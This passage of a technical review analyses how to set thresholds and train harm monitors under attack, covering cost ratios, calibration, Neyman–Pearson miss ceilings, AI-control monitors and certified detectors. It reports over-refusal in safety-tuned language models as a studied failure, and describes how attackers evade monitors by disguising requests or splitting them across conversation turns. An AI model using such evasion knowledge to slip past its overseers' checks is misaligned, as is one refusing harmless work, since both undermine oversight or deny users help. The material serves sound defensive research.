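Costs can also enter through the attacker's objective. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described classification under attack as a game in which each side has its own payoff, and the two payoffs need not be opposites. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, a 2018 survey, explains that the attacker disguises positive cases as negative and that its payoff is any gain minus the cost of the disguise. The classifier has a cost for measuring features of the input, and it chooses labels to minimise its expected cost, assuming the attacker plays as well as possible.

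Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, instead consider an attacker who wants to maximize the cost of the defender's mistakes. The defender computes the expected cost of each label and picks the label with the lowest. In what they call a maxi-min attack, the attacker alters the input so that even the lowest expected cost is high.

With two classes, the attack pushes every input, harmful or benign, towards the defender's threshold. Flagging and passing have the same expected cost there, and the lower of the two expected costs is at its highest. If a miss costs as much as 99 false alarms, either option at the threshold costs 0.99 false alarms on average. An attacker who knew that a case was harmful and could push its score all the way down would do much more damage, since the resulting miss would cost as much as 99 false alarms.

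Yet the maxi-min attack can be stronger in practice, because attackers rarely solve their optimisation problem fully. Hartnett and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that sorts photos into 1,000 classes, 100 of which they arbitrarily labelled sensitive. They set the cost of mistaking a sensitive class for a non-sensitive one at 200, the reverse mistake at 5, and mistakes within either group at 1 or 2. When the network chose the most probable class, attacks aimed at costly labels raised the average cost per photo from 6.47 to 8.45. The maxi-min attack raised it to 13.94 while causing fewer mistakes.

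The advantage depended on the number of search steps the attacker took per photo, which was ten in that test. Against a defender who chose labels by expected cost, the maxi-min attack became less effective relative to the targeted attacks as the number of steps grew.

### Why calibration matters to both sides

Decisions based on expected cost require accurate probabilities from the model. If a model is calibrated, then, for example, 1% of the cases to which it gives a 1% probability of harm are harmful. Chen and colleagues warn that large networks are usually overconfident. An overconfident monitor might give a 0.5% probability to cases that are harmful 2% of the time. With a cost ratio of 99, it would pass these cases when it should flag them.

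Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides the model's raw scores by a constant T, chosen on held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. Hartnett and colleagues found that a T of 1.124 worked best for their network. With two classes and equal costs, this would change no decisions, because a probability of 50% stays at 50%. With a cost ratio of 99, it would lower the cutoff from 1% to about 0.57% on the original scale, so the monitor would flag more.

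The attacker also needs good probabilities, to find the point where the defender's options have the same expected cost. The table shows the average cost per photo when the defender chose the label with the lowest expected cost.

| Attack | Defender not calibrated | Defender calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.38 | 2.35 |
| Aimed at costly labels | 2.98 | 3.25 |
| Maxi-min, attacker not calibrated | 3.50 | 3.38 |
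| Maxi-min, attacker calibrated | 4.16 | 3.39 |

Calibration clearly helped the defender in only one case, when the attacker had also calibrated. It made the targeted attack more damaging, and the other differences are within the margin of error. Hartnett and colleagues treated the choices as a game and found that the only stable outcome is for both sides to calibrate. However, they chose T using ordinary photos, and probabilities that are accurate for those may not be accurate for photos an attacker has altered.

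Training with costs also changes what the model's output probabilities mean. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) shows that when one class has 99 times the weight of the other, the best output for the heavier class is high unless that class's true probability is very low. If the harmful class has the larger weight, a case with a true 1% chance of harm should get an output of 50%. A developer who trains with this weight should keep the threshold at 50%. Lowering it to 1% would count the cost twice, and the monitor would flag any case with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm.

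### What an extreme weight does

Suppose a developer multiplies the loss on harmful cases by a very large number. In ordinary training with the log loss, a harmful case pulls its score up with a force equal to its weight times 1 − p, where p is the model's probability of harm. A benign case pulls its score down with a force equal to its weight times p. If the classes are the same size and the weights average 1, a harmful-to-benign weight ratio of 99 gives harmful cases a weight of 1.98 and benign cases 0.02. At a ratio of 10,000, the benign weight is 0.0002, so a benign case that the monitor flags with near certainty pulls no harder than a harmful case that already has a probability of 99.99%.

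When each harmful example is weighted a million times, the easiest way for the model to reduce its loss is to raise every score. This weighting has the same effect on the loss as copying each harmful example a million times. *Linear Classifiers Under Infinite Imbalance* (2021) analyzes a related case, in which one class becomes infinitely larger than the other. Under certain conditions on the data, the constant that a linear classifier adds to every score grows without limit, while the coefficients on the input's features stay bounded. Eventually the constant outweighs any evidence in the input, and the classifier gives every case the same label.

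The worked example shows how quickly this can happen. Half of all cases are harmful, and an attacker lowers the harmful cases' scores by 1, to a mean of 3. The table gives the best threshold for each cost ratio, where a false alarm has a cost of 1.

| Cost ratio | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 67 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 1.2% | 23% | 174 |
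| 99 | −0.03 | 0.12% | 51% | 317 |
| 1,000 | −0.80 | 0.007% | 79% | 430 |
| 10,000 | −1.57 | 0.0002% | 94% | 483 |

Flagging everything costs 500 units at any ratio, so at a ratio of 10,000 the monitor's cost is only 17 units lower than that of blocking all traffic without a monitor. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) reports a similar result for language models that check actions before they run. Where misses dominated the cost, the best checker improved on rejecting everything by at most 0.03 units of utility in five of six settings and 0.08 in the sixth.

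Flagging nearly everything can be the correct response to the stated costs. Hartnett and colleagues observe that a threshold rule also does this as the cost of a miss goes to infinity. A developer who finds the result absurd has probably overstated the cost ratio or left out a cost of false alarms. Training adds a separate danger, because a network that gets almost no signal from benign cases may stop learning to tell them from harmful ones.

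Fine-tuned language models show a milder version of this drift. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) examines models trained on harmful prompts paired with refusals. After training, two of them resisted over 90% of attacks, but refusal rates on harmless prompts that looked toxic passed 20%. The probability of refusing normal prompts reached about 10% during the early and middle stages of training.

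A larger weight can also increase the cost it is meant to reduce. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) varied the weight on refusals while training models that write code. For one model, doubling the weight from its best value raised the success rate of attacks from 35% to 59%. For another, it raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 15%. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in photo classifiers, where the total cost first fell as λ grew and then rose above its starting point. They suggest that the network had begun to neglect ordinary inputs.

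### Keeping the benign cases in training

Developers usually protect ordinary accuracy by giving it a separate term, like the first term in Zhang and Evans's objective, and limiting how much of it they will give up. Zhang and Evans tried values of α across several orders of magnitude. They kept those with an ordinary error below 4% on digits, or 35% on colour photos, and chose the one with the lowest error under attack. The chosen value ranged from 0.04 to 10 depending on the task, so a developer can't reuse one task's value for another.

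A limit on overall error suits a monitor less well. If half of the validation cases are benign, a 4% limit allows up to 8% of the benign cases to trigger false alarms. If only 1% of the validation cases are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything meets the limit. A limit on the false-alarm rate would avoid both problems.

Developers can also limit the weights. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) gives each example a weight of 1 + λ × cost, then rescales the weights to average 1. Rescaling keeps the total loss steady but doesn't change the ratio between the weights of high-cost and low-cost examples, so λ must be modest to prevent the collapse. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (2026) attacks the model during training, measures which classes fail, and adjusts their weights using a running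 average to reduce the effect of any one noisy measurement. These weights are based on measured errors, so a developer would still have to add the costs.

*Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which appeared at a 2025 conference, is the most direct successor to Zhang and Evans's work. Its method classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the most common answer. It then uses the vote shares to compute a certified radius, a distance within which no attack can change the label. This works on much larger networks than the earlier bound. The certificate ignores harmless confusions, so it is stronger when there are many classes. With two classes, only one confusion is possible, and the certificate reduces to the standard one.

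Xin and colleagues' training method is still relevant to a monitor. Its loss has one term for ordinary accuracy and two that enlarge the radius, one for costly examples and one for the rest. An example drops out of its radius term once its radius passes a set limit, so training stops trying to enlarge the radius of examples that are already safe. Even so, when they raised both robustness weights from 1 to 6, the certified share of costly examples rose from 22% to 81% and overall accuracy fell from 69% to 58%. They settled on 3. For simpler methods that only reweight examples, they tried factors from 1 to 2, and 1.1 was best for nearly every cost matrix. One of their tests set the cost of a missed cancer at ten times that of a false alarm. In practice, they used the costs to choose which examples got extra weight but limited the amount to preserve accuracy.

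Another safeguard is to make the benign examples harder. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a model that screens prompts against an automated attacker, which applies the same disguises to harmful and harmless requests. If only harmful requests were disguised, the model could learn to flag the disguise. Because harmless ones are disguised too, it has to rely on the underlying request.

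## The case for a fixed ceiling on misses

The methods in the last section only work if someone can say how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. When a miss would be a catastrophe, sensible people may give answers that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the best threshold changes with the answer. But an overseer who can't answer that question may still be able to say how many misses are tolerable, such as one in every hundred harmful requests. The developer can then look for the monitor that raises the fewest false alarms without exceeding that ceiling.

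### Capping one error and minimising the other

This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who devised it for testing hypotheses. With m for the miss rate, f for the false-alarm rate and α for the ceiling, the problem is

$$\min f \quad \text{subject to} \quad m \le \alpha.$$

Choosing a classifier under a fixed ceiling on the miss rate requires neither costs nor a base rate, so a sudden, large increase in harmful requests does not change the choice as long as they are the same kind of request as before.

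In the worked example, benign scores average 0 and an attacker has pushed harmful scores down to an average of 3. A 1% ceiling on misses puts the threshold at 0.67, where the monitor flags 25% of benign cases. Lowering the ceiling to 0.1% moves the threshold to −0.09, where the monitor flags 54% of benign cases.

Real data can be harder to handle. In *Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2015) used the activity of 10,707 genes to identify high-risk patients in a German trial on neuroblastoma, a cancer. They compared a classifier with a 5% ceiling on missed high-risk patients with three ordinary classifiers, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of the data.

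| Classifier | High-risk patients missed | Low-risk patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With a 5% ceiling | 3.8% | 76.1% |
| Naive Bayes | 30.8% | 15.0% |
| Penalised logistic regression | 52.9% | 10.3% |
| Support vector machine | 60.3% | 57.3% |

The average miss rate stayed under the ceiling, but the classifier flagged three quarters of the low-risk patients. It had only 41 high-risk patients to learn from in each split.

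### A weight that the data determine

A ceiling may look quite different from a cost, but a standard technique turns one into the other. The developer adds the ceiling to the objective with a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and minimises

$$f + \lambda\,(m - \alpha).$$

For any fixed λ, this is a cost-sensitive problem. Let p_h(x) be how common an input x is among harmful cases and p_b(x) how common it is among benign ones. Flagging x adds p_b(x) to the false-alarm rate and takes p_h(x) off the miss rate, so it pays whenever

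$$\frac{p_h(x)}{p_b(x)} > \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

*QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) uses the same argument to prove the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but caps false alarms instead of misses. Under the lemma, no rule has a lower rate of one error than a likelihood-ratio test with the same rate of the other.

The developer still has to find λ. If it is too small, the monitor's miss rate exceeds α. If it is too large, the miss rate falls below α, but the monitor raises more false alarms than necessary. Tian and Feng (2021), in *Neyman-Pearson Multi-class Classification via Cost-sensitive Learning*, automate this search for any classifier that outputs probabilities. Their method also handles ceilings on several classes at once, though these can conflict. When no classifier can meet them all, the search pushes the objective above a known limit, and the algorithm reports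 that the ceilings are impossible. A single ceiling on misses can always be met, since a monitor can flag everything.

In the worked example, a 1% ceiling on misses gives a λ of about 12, and a 0.1% ceiling gives about 118. Because λ multiplies an error rate, converting it to a cost ratio requires the base rate. A λ of 12 treats a miss as 12 times as bad as a false alarm if half of all cases are harmful, and 1,180 times as bad if 1% are. An overseer who sets a ceiling therefore sets a cost ratio indirectly, and can check afterwards whether it is absurd.

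### Keeping the promise with a limited sample

In practice, the developer knows the miss rate only on a sample of harmful examples. If they set the threshold so that the monitor misses exactly 1% of the sample, they leave no margin for sampling error, and the true miss rate is about as likely to be above 1% as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this with a ceiling of 5%. They generated 1,000 data sets, tuned a threshold on each and worked out its true error rate. Only about half of the thresholds kept that rate within the ceiling. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

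Their remedy is to leave a margin of the right size. Papers on the subject usually put the ceiling on false alarms, but Tong and colleagues note that the labels are arbitrary, and that whichever error has priority can take the ceiling. For misses, the method goes as follows:

1. Set aside n harmful examples that the model never trains on, score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
2. For each rank k, consider a threshold at the k-th lowest score, which misses k − 1 of the examples.
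3. Compute the probability that this threshold's true miss rate is above α:

$$v(k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \binom{n}{j}\, \alpha^{j} (1-\alpha)^{n-j}.$$

4. Choose the largest k for which v(k) is at most δ, the risk of breaking the ceiling that the developer will accept.

The formula can be derived from q, the score below which exactly a share α of all harmful cases fall. The threshold breaks the ceiling only if it lies above q, which requires fewer than k of the n examples to score below q. Each example scores below q with probability α, so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. The method works regardless of how the scores are distributed or what kind of model produced them. To cap false alarms instead, the developer sorts benign examples by score and puts the threshold near the high end of the list.

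With 1,000 harmful examples and a 1% ceiling on misses, a threshold that misses 10 of them has a 58% chance of exceeding the ceiling. To bring that chance below 5%, the threshold can miss at most 4.

The strictest choice is k = 1, a threshold that misses none of the examples. Its risk of breaking the ceiling is (1 − α)^n, so no threshold from the sample will do unless

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad \text{or} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

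With δ at 5%, a 1% ceiling needs 299 harmful examples and a 0.1% ceiling needs 2,995. These are in addition to the examples used for training. Anthropic's set of real overstepping actions in Claude Code held 52, so even a classifier that caught them all could not support a ceiling below 5.6%.

Small samples also cause more false alarms, because the margin has to be wider. The table shows the method applied to the worked example under attack, with a 1% ceiling and δ at 5%. The last column gives the median result, because the threshold varies with the sample.

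| Harmful examples held out | Misses allowed | Typical false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 27% |
| Unlimited | 1% of them | 25% |

*Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) notes that no method that converges on the best capped classifier can be sure of respecting the ceiling with a finite sample. Developers who want to use fewer examples can accept a weaker guarantee, that the miss rate stays under the ceiling on average over all the samples they might have drawn. In the same setting this takes only 99 harmful examples, but a developer with 99 examples and no misses still has a 37% chance of a true miss rate above 1%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee for language model monitors and favours the stricter one when a single violation would have very serious consequences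 and there is enough data.

Tong and colleagues tried their method on forecasts of mass killings by states, where the ceiling limits the share of killings that the forecast misses. The data had 6,365 observations but only 60 onsets of mass killing. They suggested that a ceiling of 20%, held with 90% confidence, might suit political scientists who want no more than 40% false alarms. With half of the onsets held out, the method could not have supported a ceiling below 7.4% with the same confidence.

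Building the ceiling into training takes far more data than applying it to the threshold. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, prove that a blend of several simple classifiers stays within a ceiling α with probability 1 − δ if its observed loss on harmful examples is at most α − κ/√n, where n is the number of those examples and κ grows with the number of classifiers. For only two classifiers, a 1% ceiling and a δ of 5%, their formula with the common hinge loss requires about 1.4 million harmful examples. This figure is pessimistic because the proof has to cover every possible blend, but it helps explain why most developers apply the ceiling to the threshold.

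Some monitors have no threshold to adjust. For example, a company may instruct a general-purpose language model to answer "block" or "allow", in which case it can adjust only the instructions. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, cap misses in this setting. They generate a pool of candidate instructions and use held-out attacks to compute an upper confidence limit on each one's miss rate. Among the candidates whose limit is under the ceiling, they choose the one that lets through the most benign requests. If no candidate qualifies, the procedure returns nothing.

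Testing more candidates makes it more likely that one will pass by luck, so Jawad and colleagues divide δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, a 1% ceiling requires 597 held-out attacks instead of 299. A second version of the procedure rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results. It uses the held-out attacks only through a filter that gives out very little information about them, which keeps the guarantee valid. On four data sets, covering attacks such as prompt injection and leaks of sensitive information, the chosen instructions consistently kept the miss rate under the ceiling on new test cases.

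### Adding an opponent

*Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) replaces the randomly arriving harmful cases considered so far with an attacker. A defender decides whether a sequence of observations came from a normal source, which the defender knows only from training data. The attacker takes a sequence from another source and alters it to pass as normal, within a limit on the total distortion. For instance, a forensic analyst might have to decide which camera took a photo after someone has tried to erase the camera's traces. The defender must keep false alarms under a ceiling, while the attacker tries to cause as many misses as possible.

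Longer sequences usually make the defender's task easier, and both error rates can shrink exponentially with length. But if the attacker's distortion limit is large enough to make sequences from one source look like they came from the other, the miss rate does not approach zero as the sequences get longer. Barni and Tondi call the set of sources that an attacker can hide in this way the indistinguishability region.

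Tondi, Merhav and Barni (2018), in *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries*, let the attacker alter normal sequences as well, to cause false alarms, and compare two versions of the game. In the version with a ceiling, the defender has to keep the false-alarm rate below e^(−rn), where n is the length of the sequence and r is a rate set in advance. This must hold against the worst attack on normal sequences. The defender then minimises misses. In the version with a weighted sum, the defender minimises

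$$m + e^{an} f,$$

where a sets how heavily false alarms count.

With a ceiling on false alarms, the miss rate at equilibrium is whatever the attacker can force under that ceiling. With a weighted sum, the miss rate shrinks at the same pace as the weighted false-alarm rate, so the parameter a links the two error rates. The ceiling also simplifies the defender's decision. For long sequences, the defender has one strategy that is best whatever the attacker does, and it requires no knowledge of the abnormal source. With a weighted sum, the defender has to work out the attacker's best attack before responding to it.

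Neither version protects the defender against a strong enough attacker, because both have the same indistinguishability region. For most ordinary measures of distortion, the region's size depends only on the sum of the attacker's distortion limits for normal and abnormal sequences.

If the ceiling applies to misses instead, the miss rate stays under it against every attack within the assumed limit, and a stronger attacker causes more false alarms. The table shows this for single cases in the worked example. One defender uses a 1% ceiling on misses. The other minimises a weighted sum in which the miss rate counts 12 times as much as the false-alarm rate, a weight chosen so that both defenders set the same threshold when the attacker can lower harmful scores by 1. Both know the attacker's strength and adjust their thresholds to it.

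| Attacker lowers harmful scores by | Ceiling: misses | Ceiling: false alarms | Weighted sum: misses | Weighted sum: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.7% | 0.44% | 8.4% |
| 1 | 1% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| 2 | 1% | 63% | 1.3% | 59% |
| 3 | 1% | 91% | 0.14% | 98% |

Without an attack, the weighted sum leads to fewer misses than the ceiling, because preventing them adds few false alarms. When the problem gets easier, a fixed ceiling reduces only false alarms, which an overseer worried about catastrophe might not want. Against the strongest attacker, the weighted monitor flags nearly everything, so its misses fall again. The ceiling makes the miss rate predictable, provided the defender is right about what the attacker can do.

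### When attacks differ from the sample

The main objection to a ceiling on misses concerns that proviso. The order-statistic method assumes that future harmful cases come from the same distribution as the held-out sample, which Tong and colleagues list as a limitation. Jawad and colleagues make the same assumption about attacks. But an adaptive attacker tries different disguises and keeps those that work, so the requests that reach the monitor are not a random draw from that distribution.

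In the worked example, suppose the developer uses undisguised harmful cases to set the threshold for a 1% ceiling on misses, which puts it at 1.67. If attackers then learn to lower their scores by 1, the monitor misses 9.2% of harmful cases, and 37% if they learn to lower them by 2. A larger sample of undisguised cases would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the miss rate when nobody disguises anything.

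A filter's miss rate on test data can be far from its miss rate under attack. The story filter that Ziegler and colleagues trained had 2 misses in 2,447 test snippets, which supports a ceiling of about 0.26% with 95% confidence, yet contractors with a word-swap tool could still fool it in 26 minutes on average.

Statisticians have partly addressed the problem of changing data. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) handles changes in both classes by combining samples from before and after the change. This method suits a monitor whose users slowly change their habits. It is less useful against a new attack, because the defender has no sample of the attack until some attempts are caught or do damage.

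A theorem in La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, makes the importance of the miss rate explicit, and also what kind of miss rate a guarantee requires. They study attackers who split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over a conversation of N turns. At each turn, a monitor decides whether answering is safe, and the system refuses if it is not. A conversation can only end in harm if the monitor wrongly passes at least one turn, so

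$$\text{probability of failure} \;\le\; N \times \text{miss rate}.$$

On benign conversations, the system keeps at least a share of 1 minus the false-alarm rate of the helpfulness that a perfect monitor would allow. (The first result assumes that refusing every request is always safe, and the second that helpfulness adds up turn by turn.)

Misses therefore accumulate over a conversation, while false alarms do not. With a miss rate of 0.1%, the probability of failure over 100 turns is at most 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% requires a miss rate of 0.01%, a ceiling that takes 29,956 harmful examples to support even when attacks are random. A false-alarm rate of 10% reduces helpfulness by at most 10%, however long the conversation is. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that monitors of long interactions should keep misses very low even if that means more unnecessary refusals.

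However, the miss rate in the theorem is the highest over all conversations an attacker could choose, whereas a sample gives an average. If a monitor always gives the same verdict on the same conversation and passes even one unsafe conversation, its worst-case miss rate is 100% and the bound guarantees nothing. La Malfa and colleagues prove that a monitor can have an average error arbitrarily close to zero and still fail every time against an attacker who targets the conversations it gets wrong. In their example, two requests are harmless separately but harmful together, and the pair hardly ever occurs in the sample, so a monitor that passes everything looks almost perfect on that sample.

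Guarding against the worst case without knowing the attack can cause many false alarms. Suppose that three pieces out of 20 are harmful together, and the developer does not know which of the 1,140 possible combinations it is. The developer sees 20 labelled conversations, each with at most five of the pieces. Another of their theorems shows that a monitor that must catch the harmful combination with 95% probability, whichever it is, will also flag an average of about 60% or more of the harmless combinations.

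These difficulties help explain why operators usually cap false alarms. Benign examples are plentiful, so the 2,995 needed for a 0.1% ceiling are easy to collect. Ordinary traffic also changes over time, but users rarely change it on purpose to defeat the monitor. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) caps false alarms for monitors that read AI agents' activations. It sets thresholds from the ranked scores of benign examples, and sets none where there are too few examples to support the chosen false-alarm rate. It also notes that low false-alarm rates are central to AI control, a field in which a trusted monitor selects a less trusted model's actions for audit.

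But a ceiling on false alarms still lets attackers raise the rate of misses, the error that worries the overseer more. In the worked example, a 1% ceiling on false alarms puts the threshold at 2.33. The monitor then misses 4.7% of harmful cases when nobody disguises them, 25% when attackers lower the scores by 1, and 63% when they lower them by 2. The false alarm rate stays at 1% in all three cases.

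Developers who still want a ceiling on misses can calibrate it on attacked examples. Tondi and colleagues require their ceiling to hold under the worst attack on the class it protects. For misses, that means the strongest disguises testers can find for harmful requests. A 95% guarantee then covers only attackers who are no better than the testers, so it is weaker than it sounds. A ceiling on misses also gives developers no reason to attack the benign examples.

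## The case for attacking only one side in training

Standard adversarial training prepares a spam filter for attacks on both spam and honest email. Spammers have no reason to get honest email blocked, so part of that effort is wasted. Pfrommer and colleagues see the same pattern in malware, hate speech, insurance claims and financial fraud, where attackers only try to make harmful cases look benign. One-sided training therefore attacks only the harmful examples.

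The case for attacking only one side depends on which errors an attacker will try to cause, which is a separate question from what those errors cost. The worked example shows how the two interact. Suppose half of all cases are harmful, and the real attacker lowers harmful scores by 1 and never changes benign ones. One developer trains against that attacker. Another also trains against an attacker who raises benign scores by 1. Each developer chooses the threshold that is best under their own assumptions. The table shows how each threshold performs against the real attacker when a false alarm costs 1 unit.

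| Cost ratio | Developer prepares for | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both attacks | 2.00 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 91 |
| 1 | Disguised harm only | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 67 |
| 99 | Both attacks | −0.30 | 0.05% | 62% | 333 |
| 99 | Disguised harm only | −0.03 | 0.12% | 51% | 317 |

When misses and false alarms cost the same, preparing for the imaginary attack more than doubles the miss rate. When a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, this preparation causes extra false alarms instead, because the developer thinks the classes are harder to tell apart than they are and lowers the threshold to avoid misses. The total cost then rises by only 5%. So when misses cost far more than false alarms, most of the benefit of one-sided training has to come from better scores rather than a better threshold.

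### A game with a false-alarm cost

Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, model a defender who worries about both errors and an attacker who cares only about one. The defender faces an attacker with probability π and an ordinary user otherwise. Ordinary users behave at random, in a pattern both players know. The attacker chooses an input x that is worth R(x) and loses D if the defender flags it:

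$$U_A = R(x) - D \cdot F(x),$$

where F(x) is 1 if the defender flags x and 0 otherwise. The attacker keeps R(x) even when caught, like the owner of a malicious app that earns money before the app store removes it. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains and also pays for false alarms:

$$U_D = -U_A - \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\, C_{\text{fa}}\, f.$$

Here f is the false-alarm rate, and (1 − π)/π is the number of ordinary users for each attacker.

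The two payoffs do not add up to zero, because a false alarm hurts the defender without helping the attacker. But the false-alarm cost f depends only on the defender's choice of classifier. Adding f to the attacker's payoff makes the payoffs add up to zero without changing the attacker's best input against any given classifier, because f is the same whichever input the attacker chooses. The defender's payoff does not change, so both players have the same best responses as before, and the two games have the same equilibria.

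This makes the game much easier to solve, because standard linear programming can find the equilibria of a zero-sum game. It also means the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum expected payoff, whatever the attacker does. The result holds even if an attack harms the defender more or less than it benefits the attacker, since that difference depends only on the attacker's choice.

The equivalence matters for training because the simulated opponent in a zero-sum game is nominally rewarded for false alarms. This does no harm as long as the opponent can alter only harmful cases. To make training one-sided, the developer has to restrict what the opponent can change but doesn't have to adjust its reward.

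At equilibrium, the defender usually has to randomize the threshold, because an attacker who knew a fixed threshold would stay just below it. More valuable attacks are more likely to be detected, just enough to leave the attacker indifferent between them. If the attacker loses 10 units when caught, an attack worth one unit more has a detection probability 10 percentage points higher.

The attacker imitates ordinary users, but only in the range of behaviour that pays best. For an input that the defender sometimes flags and sometimes passes, the attacker uses it with probability

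$$a(x) = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \cdot \frac{C_{\text{fa}}}{D} \cdot p_b(x),$$

where p_b(x) is how common the input is among ordinary users. It follows that such an input is harmful with probability C_fa/(C_fa + D). This is Elkan's threshold, with D as the cost of a miss. The attacker sends just enough attacks to make flagging and passing equally costly for the defender. If D is 99 times C_fa, 1% of these inputs come from attackers.

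Dritsoula and colleagues point out that their model does not cover a filter that blocks spam immediately, because blocked spam earns the spammer nothing. A monitor that reviews conversations after they happen and closes accounts fits the model better than one that stops a request before the AI system answers. A game with immediate blocking would still be equivalent to a zero-sum game if the defender lost exactly what the attacker gained, because the false-alarm cost would still depend only on the classifier.

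### Detectors that additions cannot fool

Malware authors need to keep the harmful part of a program working, but they can easily add harmless content. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes two defences based on this asymmetry. The first uses only features that are hard for an attacker to change. The second uses features that an attacker can only increase, together with a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature increases. The paper proves that any robust classifier can take the second form with the right feature processing.

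*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that the best current attacks never evade monotone detectors, but that these detectors are often much less accurate on unaltered files. They can't count a harmless feature as evidence that a file is safe, because an attacker could add that feature to any file.

Herzog and colleagues' own design aims to reduce this drawback. Many detectors add up the evidence from all of a file's features, so enough harmless features can outweigh a malicious one. This design takes the maximum instead, which keeps the strongest malicious evidence however much an attacker adds. Only the final part of the network then has to be monotone.

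Applying the constraint to every file can also reduce detection. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) discusses an earlier classifier that was monotone for both benign and malicious programs, which lowered its detection rate over time by 13%. The paper instead requires robustness to insertions only when the PDF is malicious. This still has a drawback, because a classifier that must withstand more changes must also recognise more malicious files that resemble benign ones.

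### Certificates for one class

Monotone detectors guard against additions, but an attacker may also be able to change the existing content. Pfrommer and colleagues designed feature-convex networks to guarantee that no sufficiently small change of any kind can hide a harmful input. They call the class that needs this protection the sensitive class, which in a monitor is the harmful class.

The network uses a fixed function φ to turn the input x into a list of features, then a learned function g to turn those features into a score. It flags x when the score is above zero. g must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards like a bowl. Developers can ensure this by keeping most of the network's weights from going negative and using the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

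A convex function never falls below any of its tangent planes. The tangent at an input's features therefore gives a floor under the score after any change δ:

$$g(\varphi(x+\delta)) \;\ge\; g(\varphi(x)) - \mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\lVert \nabla g(\varphi(x)) \rVert_*\, \lVert \delta \rVert.$$

Lip(φ) is the most that the features can move for each unit of change in the input, and the gradient ∇g measures how steeply the score changes with the features. (The asterisk marks the norm that matches the one used to measure δ.) The network keeps flagging the input as long as the floor is above zero, so the certified radius is

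$$r(x) = \frac{g(\varphi(x))}{\mathrm{Lip}(\varphi)\,\lVert \nabla g(\varphi(x)) \rVert_*}.$$

A one-dimensional example with a score of x² − 1 shows why only one class gets a certificate. At x = 3 the score is 8 and the slope is 6, so the certified radius is 8/6, or about 1.33. The input would have to move by 2 to escape detection, so the certificate is valid but conservative. At x = 0 the score is −1 and the slope is zero, so the tangent is a flat line at −1, but any move of more than 1 triggers a false alarm. The tangent bounds the score only from below, so it can't guarantee that a benign input's score stays below zero.

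This formula needs one forward pass and one backward pass, while other certification methods often have to run the network thousands of times or solve a large optimisation problem. Pfrommer and colleagues tested it on several datasets, including malware files converted to images with one pixel per byte and small photos of cats and dogs from CIFAR10. The table gives the average time per input in seconds.

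| Method | Malware | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-convex network | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Randomised smoothing with Gaussian noise | 112 | 5.8 |
| Bound propagation, on a smaller network | 6.1 | 9.1 |

When the attacker's budget limited the sum of all changes to the pixels, the certified radii were similar to or larger than those of the other methods on all four data sets. On malware, they were about 100 times larger than with randomised smoothing. Under two other common measures of change, they were comparable but not the largest.

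In the malware result, a radius of r protects against arbitrary changes to up to r bytes. But Pfrommer and colleagues do not expect the result to have much immediate practical effect, because reordering unrelated instructions can change many bytes. The network was also tested on distinguishing one family of malware from 24 others, not on distinguishing malware from clean programs, which licensing rules generally prevent researchers from sharing.

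Convexity limits what the network learns in practice. Pfrommer and colleagues prove that a convex network could classify every cat and dog in the training photos correctly, even without the feature step. But with cats as the sensitive class, their best training accuracy without that step was 73.4%, and accuracy on new photos was 57.3%. Adding the step raised accuracy but generally reduced the certified radii.

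The comparisons used thresholds at which each method was equally accurate on both classes. The rankings might differ at the low thresholds appropriate for a high cost ratio. The comparisons don't isolate the benefit of protecting only one class either, because the other methods also use different kinds of network.

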